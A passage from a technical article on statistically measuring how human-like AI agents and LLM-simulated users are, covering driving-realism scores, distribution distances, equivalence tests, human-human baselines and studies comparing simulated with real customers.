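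Under this formula, even a replay of the real traffic scores only 0.722, because its score on a feature depends on how widely the recorded values are spread. The replay scores 1 on a feature if all the recorded values fall into one bin of the histogram, but 0.1 if they spread evenly over ten bins. It got 1.000 for collisions and 0.330 for acceleration. No other histogram gives the recorded values a higher geometric mean probability than their own, so a perfect simulator, whose 32 versions would differ as real drivers do, would score below the replay. The score has no human-human baseline, because each scene has only one real continuation.

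Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, tested a later version of the score by altering recorded traffic. On scenes without collisions or road departures, the replay scored 0.82 and a random policy 0.454. Adding one collision to each of the 32 versions reduced the replay's score to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of a single version hardly changed it, because the program only records whether a version contains a collision. Cornelisse recommends using measures that account for when events happen, and assessing safety separately.

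### Separate scores for actions and sequences

Chi and colleagues measured the mix of actions separately from their order. They ran COGENT and three simpler agents on 43 tasks on a Windows computer and compared them with 339 recordings of people successfully completing the same tasks. For the mix, they pooled all actions and calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For order, they took an agent's sequence and a person's, cut the longer one to the length of the shorter, and divided the edit distance between them by that length.

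| | Distance in action mix | Sequence distance |
|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 0.272 | 0.511 |
| Computer-using agent | 0.370 | 0.595 |
| Same agent, told to act like a user | 0.418 | 0.612 |
| Same instructions, majority vote of five proposals | 0.389 | 0.532 |

COGENT's mix of actions was significantly closer to people's than any other agent's. Its action sequences were significantly closer to people's than those of the first two alternatives, but not significantly closer than those of the agent that voted among five proposals, which used about as much computing as COGENT. Much of COGENT's advantage in matching the order of people's actions may therefore come from extra computation rather than from its model of the mind.

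The average sequence distance between two people was 0.344, so every agent was further from people than people were from each other. These figures may understate the agents' distance from people. The comparison ignores whatever remains of the longer sequence, so an agent that gives up early can score well if its first few actions look human. COGENT's sequences had 18.8 actions on average, while people's had 30.1.

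### Scoring recorded actions

Agent Behavior Maps, the method of Fujikawa and colleagues, keeps the full history without needing windows or a distance between sequences. Because the environment's probabilities cancel, the log ratio for two agents A and B depends only on their policies:

$$\log\frac{P_A(\tau)}{P_B(\tau)}=\sum_{t<T}\log\frac{\pi_A(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_B(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

The researchers therefore do not need to model the website or simulator. They show each language model the same recorded trajectories and measure the probability it gives to every recorded action. Models that give similar probabilities lie close together on the map.

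To check the method, they also ran eight models and measured the divergence between their trajectories directly. The map's distances ranked the 28 pairs of models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.95), but typically overestimated the divergence by a factor of 7.5. The distances therefore show which agents are more alike, but not by how much. The theoretical guarantees cover only agents that are already similar, and they weaken as trajectories get longer, because an agent's own histories drift away from the recorded ones.

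Although the method compares agents with each other and people do not supply probabilities for their actions, an analyst can still use recordings of people to tell which of two agents is closer to them. The average log probability that an agent assigns to human actions equals a constant minus the divergence of people's trajectories from the agent's. The constant is the same for every agent, so it cancels in a comparison of two agents. In the two-button task, a perfect imitation scores −0.33 per press, a coin toss −0.69 and the agent that rarely switches −2.08. The coin toss is therefore much closer to people than that agent is, although all three press A and B equally often.

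This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also tests the agent only on histories that people produced. An agent could predict human actions well and still stop behaving like a person after its first unusual choice, and only a live run would reveal this.

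## From a test result to a claim of human-likeness

If the firm compares its agent with 40 people and the test does not reject the null hypothesis, the firm can't conclude that the agent behaves like people, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. With three agent sessions and three human sessions, for example, the test can never reject at the 5% level, so every agent would pass if a non-significant result counted as a match. A developer could then make any agent look human by recording fewer sessions.

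### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test removes this incentive by reversing the hypotheses. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, start from a distance d between distributions and an equivalence margin θ, below which differences count as unimportant. The hypotheses are then

$$H_0: d(P_A, P_H) \ge \theta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: d(P_A, P_H) < \theta$$

where P_A is the agent's distribution and P_H the human one. Rejecting H₀ is now evidence that the agent is close to people, and the 5% limit applies to the error of declaring an agent equivalent when its true distance is θ or more. A study that is too small fails to show equivalence, and a very large one no longer fails an agent for pauses that are 20 milliseconds too long. Drug researchers were the first to use such tests, to check whether cheaper drugs worked as well as established ones.

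For a single average, the simplest method is a pair of one-sided tests, one for whether the agent's mean is too low by at least θ and the other for whether it is too high by at least θ. The agent passes if the tests reject both possibilities, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −θ and θ. Suppose again that people's average pause per session has a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and that the firm sets the margin θ at 100 milliseconds. With 40 sessions per group, the interval extends about 149 milliseconds on either side of the observed difference, so it is too wide to fit inside the margin and the agent cannot pass. With 400 sessions per group, it extends 47 milliseconds on either side, and an agent with exactly the human mean would pass about 94% of the time.

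This covers only the mean, and an agent with the right mean could still vary far too little. For the whole distribution of one feature, the firm can put an upper limit on the true Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, state a bound on how far an empirical distribution function can stray from the true one:

$$P\left(\max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

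Allowing each sample a 2.5% chance of error gives ε = √(ln 80 / (2n)), which is 0.234 for 40 sessions. The true gap is therefore at most D + 0.468 with 95% confidence. Even if the two samples were identical, the true gap could be as large as 0.47, which is more than the 0.31 gap produced by a shift of 0.8 standard deviations. To show that the gap is below 0.1, the firm would need about 1,700 sessions in each sample, and even then an agent that behaved exactly like people would pass only half the time.

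*Similarity of samples and trimming* (2012) points out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance but far apart in total variation. Suppose an agent copies human pauses but rounds each one to the nearest 10 milliseconds. If no 10-millisecond interval contains more than 1% of people's pauses, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is at most 0.01. But all of the agent's pauses end in a zero, compared with about a tenth of human pauses, so the total variation distance is about 0.9. A website could therefore recognise the agent after a few pauses.

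For actions without a natural order, such as clicks on different buttons, *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023) develops a test that classifies two samples as equivalent if the difference between their category shares is below a threshold.

### A procedure for the energy distance

Liu and Gandy's two-sample test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and places no restriction on the shape of the distributions. Because the energy distance is twice the squared MMD with a particular kernel, the same procedure works for it. Let R be the square root of the energy distance. The firm would proceed as follows:

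1. Fix the features, their scaling and the margin θ before seeing the data.
2. Compute R between the 40 human sessions and the 40 agent sessions, counting self-pairs.
3. Draw 40 sessions with replacement from the 40 human ones, and compute R between this resample and the original human sample. Do the same for the agent, and add the two values.
4. Repeat the third step 1,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the sums, η.
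5. Declare the agent equivalent if R + η is less than θ.

The argument rests on the triangle inequality. If P̂_H and P̂_A are the two samples, then

$$R(P_H, P_A) \le R(P_H, \hat P_H) + R(\hat P_H, \hat P_A) + R(\hat P_A, P_A)$$

The middle term on the right is the distance the firm observes. The other two are the distances between each sample and the distribution it came from, which the firm cannot observe. Resampling estimates how large they could be, because a resample differs from the original sample much as the sample differs from its source. If the true distance is θ or more, then in large samples R + η falls below θ at most about 5% of the time.

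The method is cautious, because it allows for the possibility that both sampling errors hide a difference. For one normally distributed feature, these are rough values for the smallest margin that a perfect imitation of people would pass half the time:

| Sessions on each side | Smallest margin for R | Shift in the mean that gives this R |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.9 standard deviations |
| 160 | 0.34 | 0.45 standard deviations |
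| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.18 standard deviations |

With 40 sessions in each group, the firm could therefore rule out only very large differences. With the same data, it could typically use the pair of one-sided tests to show that the means differ by less than about 0.5 standard deviations, but it would learn nothing about the rest of the distribution from them.

A second version of the test needs less data. It treats the squared MMD as normally distributed around its true value and checks whether it is significantly below θ². Liu and Gandy find that this version declares equivalence too often when the margin is small, because the squared MMD does not follow a normal distribution when the true distance is close to zero. Shuffling labels can't supply the threshold for either version, because it simulates equal distributions and the null hypothesis is now that the distributions differ.

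Both versions assume independent observations, so if each person contributed several sessions, the firm would have to resample whole people.

### The human-human baseline

None of these tests supplies the margin. Liu and Gandy propose setting it to the smallest difference that the study could detect with a given power. The margin would then depend on the size of the study, and a firm with little data would get a wide one. A margin for behaviour should come from outside the comparison. The most natural source is the human-human baseline, which is the difference between two groups of people measured by the same method.

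*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* collected such a baseline. Three separate groups, 451 people in all, played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers compared each group with the others, and each of 31 simulated users with all three groups. They combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. For most behaviours, the score is twice the smaller of the two values divided by their sum. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7 out of 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the simulated users.

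| | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How they share information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the service agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Service agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The first column shows that people score only 93.5 against each other in how they react to errors, so DeepSeek-V3.1 falls about 6 points short of the human score. Without that column, a reader might take 100 as the target and put the gap at 12 points. In communication style the gap is 42 points, far more than the difference between groups of people. The scores mostly compare averages, so a simulator could score well even if all its customers behaved alike.

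The human-to-human baseline has to use samples of the same size as the agent comparison. Suppose the firm splits its 40 people into two halves of 20 and compares the halves. For one normally distributed feature, chance alone gives an average energy distance of 0.113 between the halves, counting self-pairs, but only 0.056 between two samples of 40. An agent compared with all 40 people could then look closer to people than they are to each other, only because the human comparison used fewer sessions.

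The choice of human groups also affects the margin. Random halves of one group differ only by chance, so comparing them checks the method more than it measures human variety. Groups that the firm recruited separately also differ in who took part and when. A margin based on such groups allows for these differences, which anyone repeating the study would encounter.

### One person, a group or a population

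Two individuals usually differ much more than two groups do. Suppose that a feature is normally distributed over all sessions with a standard deviation of 1, and that half of its variance comes from differences between people and half from differences between one person's sessions. The true energy distances are then:

| Comparison | Energy distance |
|---|---|
| Two people chosen at random | 0.66 on average |
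| One person chosen at random and the population | 0.33 on average |
| A perfect copy of the average person and the population | 0.028 |

An agent that copies the average person is about twelve times closer to the population than a random person is. If the firm used the distance between two individuals as its margin, this agent would pass easily, even though the standard deviation of its sessions is only 71% of the population's. If the firm instead used the population's distance from itself, which is zero, as the benchmark, a large enough study would detect that the agent differs from the population.

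The right comparison depends on what the agent is for. A game character that has to pass for one player can reasonably behave like one person, and might seem erratic if it varied as much as a whole population, but a set of simulated customers has to reproduce the variety of real customers.

Language models often fail at this second task. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, say that these models act like an "average persona". They cite a number-guessing game in which GPT-4 chose the same favourite numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose the numbers in between much less often. Most of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed compared the model with human data, but fewer than half examined how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variation than among people.

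Wu and colleagues do not require human variety in every simulation. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, neighbourhoods become segregated even when all residents follow the same simple rule. But some collective outcomes arise only when people respond differently to the same situation. A simulation of these outcomes can produce the wrong result if its agents vary too little, even if each agent behaves plausibly. When the variance is too low, Wu and colleagues recommend limiting claims to broad qualitative patterns.

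The test also compares the simulator only with the particular people sampled. The 451 people who played customers lived in the United States, and 89% of them spoke English as their main language. They were acting out a customer's problem instead of solving their own. A simulator that matched them perfectly might still differ from customers elsewhere, or from people with real money at stake.

### The navigation study

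The maze study by Colbert and Saeedi is the closest published attempt to turn a two-sample test into a measure of human-likeness. Two people and two artificial agents played the same 40 randomly generated mazes. One agent had learned to play by trial and error, using sensors that detect nearby objects. The other followed a script that had the location of every token and always sent the agent to the nearest one.

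The comparison took five steps:

1. From each episode, they drew windows of 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive positions, with replacement. They drew the same number from every episode, so that long ones did not dominate.
2. They drew 1,000 human windows and 1,000 agent windows and calculated the MMD between them. They repeated this 1,000 times.
3. They took a low percentile of these 1,000 distances as the test statistic. They call the percentile α and mostly discuss α = 0.10, the 10th percentile.
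4. They pooled the human and agent windows and drew both sets of 1,000 from the pool, again 1,000 times.
5. They defined "p" as the share of pooled distances that were larger than the test statistic.

Despite its name, this number is not an ordinary p-value and is better read as a similarity score with a maximum of about 1 − α. If people and the agent moved in exactly the same way, the distances in the second and fourth steps would have the same distribution. Since 90% of the distances lie above the 10th percentile, "p" would be close to 90%, or 1 − α in general. An ordinary p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the usual 5% threshold has no meaning here.

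Colbert and Saeedi deliberately made the test less sensitive by drawing small subsets of the windows, so that the score falls gradually. An earlier permutation test with the MMD gave p-values that were almost always zero, which made it useless for ranking agents. In a simulation with 128 normally distributed features and subsets of 100, the score was 88.5% for equal distributions. It fell to 74.4% when they shifted every feature by 0.04 standard deviations, and to 1.1% when they shifted every feature by 0.10.

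However, the score depends on the size of the subsets. Larger subsets would have given a lower score for the same difference in movement. A score of 74% therefore does not mean that an agent is 74% human, and scores from different experiments are not comparable unless the subsets were the same size.

Colbert and Saeedi also applied the method to recordings from the Navigation Turing Test, an earlier study by Devlin and colleagues in which people judged how human-like two learned agents looked in a commercial video game. The agents are called "hybrid" and "symbolic". For these data they used subsets of 250 windows. These are the scores for α = 0.10:

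| Compared with human players | 4 positions | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes: one player with the other | 70.1% | 69.1% | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| Mazes: learned agent | 74.2% | 74.6% | 74.7% | 78.3% |
| Mazes: scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Turing Test: random halves of the human episodes | 90.5% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Turing Test: hybrid agent | 19.6% | 19.7% | 20.6% | 20.9% |
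| Turing Test: symbolic agent | 8.6% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 7.8% |

In the mazes, the learned agent scored higher than the two players did against each other at three of the four window lengths. Colbert and Saeedi describe the agent as more similar to the combined players than the players are to each other. Part of this advantage comes from the design, because they compared the agent with both players pooled but the players with each other. For the squared MMD, and likewise for the energy distance, an agent A and an equal mixture of two players H₁ and H₂ satisfy

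$$d^2\left(A, \tfrac{1}{2}H_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}H_2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2(A,H_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}d^2(A,H_2) - \tfrac{1}{4}d^2(H_1,H_2)$$

If the agent differs from each player exactly as much as the players differ from each other, its squared distance from the mixture is only three quarters of the squared distance between players. Comparing the agent with each player separately would remove this advantage.

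The baseline for the Turing Test data has the opposite problem. The recordings are anonymous, so Colbert and Saeedi split the 100 human episodes at random, and the same person's episodes could end up in both halves. The method should give scores near 90% for two random halves of the same data, as it did here. These scores confirm that the method works as intended but do not measure how much one player differs from another.

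### Overlapping windows and two players

Colbert and Saeedi drew more than 300,000 windows for each maze player. Each window covers 32 positions, neighbouring windows share 31 of them, and all the windows in an episode come from one attempt at one maze. They repeated each calculation ten times, and the middle half of the results typically spanned 2 to 3 percentage points. All ten repetitions used the same episodes, so this spread reflects only the random choice of windows, not how the scores would change with other mazes or players.

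For a claim about people in general, the independent unit is the player, and the maze study had only two players. If each player and the learned agent count as one unit, there are only three ways to assign the label "agent", so a permutation test could never give a p-value below 1/3. It is easier to test whether the agent moves like one particular player in mazes of this kind. Because everyone played the same 40 mazes, a paired test could do this by swapping the labels of the agent and that player within each maze.

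The windows also limit which differences the score can detect. The learned agent averaged 288 steps per maze segment, while the two players averaged 190 and 222. It fell off the map 0.18 times per maze, compared with 0.03 and 0 for the players. A window of at most 32 positions can show how someone turns and stops, but not whether they wander. The learned agent may well have moved like a person from moment to moment while taking a less human route.

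The scripted agent's score of zero is much more convincing, because it holds for every window length and every α, and the gap between 0% and 70% is far larger than the choice of windows could cause. This agent moved differently from these two players, although we can't tell from the score how its movement differed.

The agreement with human judges is encouraging but limited. In the original study, 60 people compared videos of the two agents, and on average they judged the hybrid agent more human-like 78% of the time. The hybrid agent also scored higher for all four window lengths and all three values of α. But all 12 results come from the same recordings of one pair of agents, and a score unrelated to human-likeness would have ranked the pair correctly half the time. The result supports using short movements as one feature when ranking agents. To show that the score tracks human judgement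 in general, researchers would need to test many more agents and find that the judges' ranking predicts the scores of agents that Colbert and Saeedi had not used to develop the method.

### Distances and verdicts

A graded measure, such as a distance, is more useful than a yes-or-no test result, which depends on the amount of data as well as on the agent. A distance estimates how far the agent's behaviour is from human behaviour, so a developer can see whether a new version is closer to people than the last one, even when a test would reject both.

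But a distance on its own has no scale. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, show both why distances are useful and why this is a problem. They gave 11 language models, none of them current, the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions, such as ordering stock or bidding in auctions. In one experiment, participants ordered goods before knowing the demand, which could be anything from 1 to 300 units. The most profitable order was 225 units for a high-margin product and 75 for a low-margin one. People typically order too little of the first and too much of the second, and so did Llama 3.3 70B, with averages of 164 and 150.

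The model passed by the usual standard of replication. Zhang and colleagues then compared the full distributions using the Wasserstein distance. For a single feature, this is the area between the two cumulative curves, which equals the average amount the model's answers would have to move to match the human distribution. For the high-margin product, the distance was 35 units for Llama and 85 for GPT-4. People's orders were widely spread, while the models' orders clustered on a few values. In this experiment and three others, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of Llama's distance.

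Whether a distance of 35 units is large depends on how much human datasets differ from each other. Several research groups had already repeated each experiment with human participants at different sites, so Zhang and colleagues use the average distance between pairs of human datasets as a benchmark. A distance of 35 would be unremarkable if that average were 30, but a serious mismatch if it were 5. Dividing by the benchmark would also put different experiments on a common scale. The models' distances range from less than 1 for some prices to more than 100 for some order quantities, mostly because the units differ.

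The ratio can be unstable when the baseline distance is very small, such as the 0.028 between two sets of real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding comparison. Reporting both distances with confidence intervals is safer.

The firm can report both a distance and a verdict. It can give the energy distance between agent and human sessions, and between the sessions of two groups of people, with a confidence interval for each. If the firm fixed a margin in advance, the agent passes when the upper end of its interval is below that margin. Readers who prefer a stricter margin can apply it to the same numbers, which they could not do if the firm reported only "no significant difference".

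### Human-like behaviour and good conduct

Even an agent convincingly shown to be human-like may not be safe or good at its task. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their self-play drivers with SMART, a model that learned by imitating 52 days of recorded human driving. They measured realism with the Waymo challenge score, and safety by having each policy control one car among replayed human traffic.

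| | SMART | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | Self-play without human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Collisions with replayed traffic | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Collisions that were the policy's fault | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Collisions when the policy drove every car | 6.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

SMART had the highest realism score and the most collisions overall. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because a replayed car follows its recorded path and can drive into the tested car from behind. SMART was at fault in fewer collisions than self-play without human data, but in more than twice as many as self-play with 30 minutes of human data.

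Adding 30 minutes of human data to self-play improved both realism and safety, so these results do not mean that human-likeness makes driving more dangerous. The remaining collisions were also milder. In the severity analysis, the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% without human data to 2.0% with it. The policies learned from human data to keep their distance and wait for others, habits that are both human and safe. SMART imitated human driving more closely but was never trained among cars that react to it, which may be why it collided so often when it drove every car.

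Collisions are rare, so a realism score mostly reflects ordinary driving, and a model can gain more from realistic acceleration than it loses from a few extra crashes. People also make mistakes, and an agent whose behaviour distribution exactly matched theirs would make the same mistakes just as often.

### When simulated people are too easy

When an agent stands in for people in a test of another system, the most important question is whether its differences from people change the result. In the study with 451 people, a customer-service agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded up to 14 percentage points more often with simulated customers than with people.

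The recorded conversations suggest how this happens. In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. The human participant gave a name and postcode without writing a full sentence, answered one question with "I am not sure", and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote complete sentences with all the necessary context and finished in three turns. Simulated customers also used less accusatory language and often suggested an alternative when the agent made a mistake. The service agent therefore faced less of the missing information and impatience that make real customers difficult. The study did not vary these behaviours one at a time, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the higher success rate.

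Behaviour that is not human-like can also lower the measured success rate. The service agent succeeded less often with four smaller models trained specifically to imitate users or people than it did with real customers. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism, and all four scored low on the index. A success rate close to the human one is therefore weak evidence that a simulator behaves like people, because a simulator that is too cooperative and also forgets its instructions could reach that rate by accident.

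Correcting one behaviour can make others worse. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, so a test of politeness alone would have shown an improvement. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average error in the service agent's success rate, calculated within groups of equally difficult tasks, rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

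The success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, which often disagreed with the participants. Of the conversations that the check marked as failures, the participants considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. So even a simulator that reproduced the human success rate exactly would not show how satisfied real customers would be.

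For developers who can't afford to repeat every test with people, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The developers should report whether the service agents rank the same with people as with simulated customers. This checks whether the simulator is adequate for the decision it is meant to support, so a simulator that differs measurably from people could still pass.
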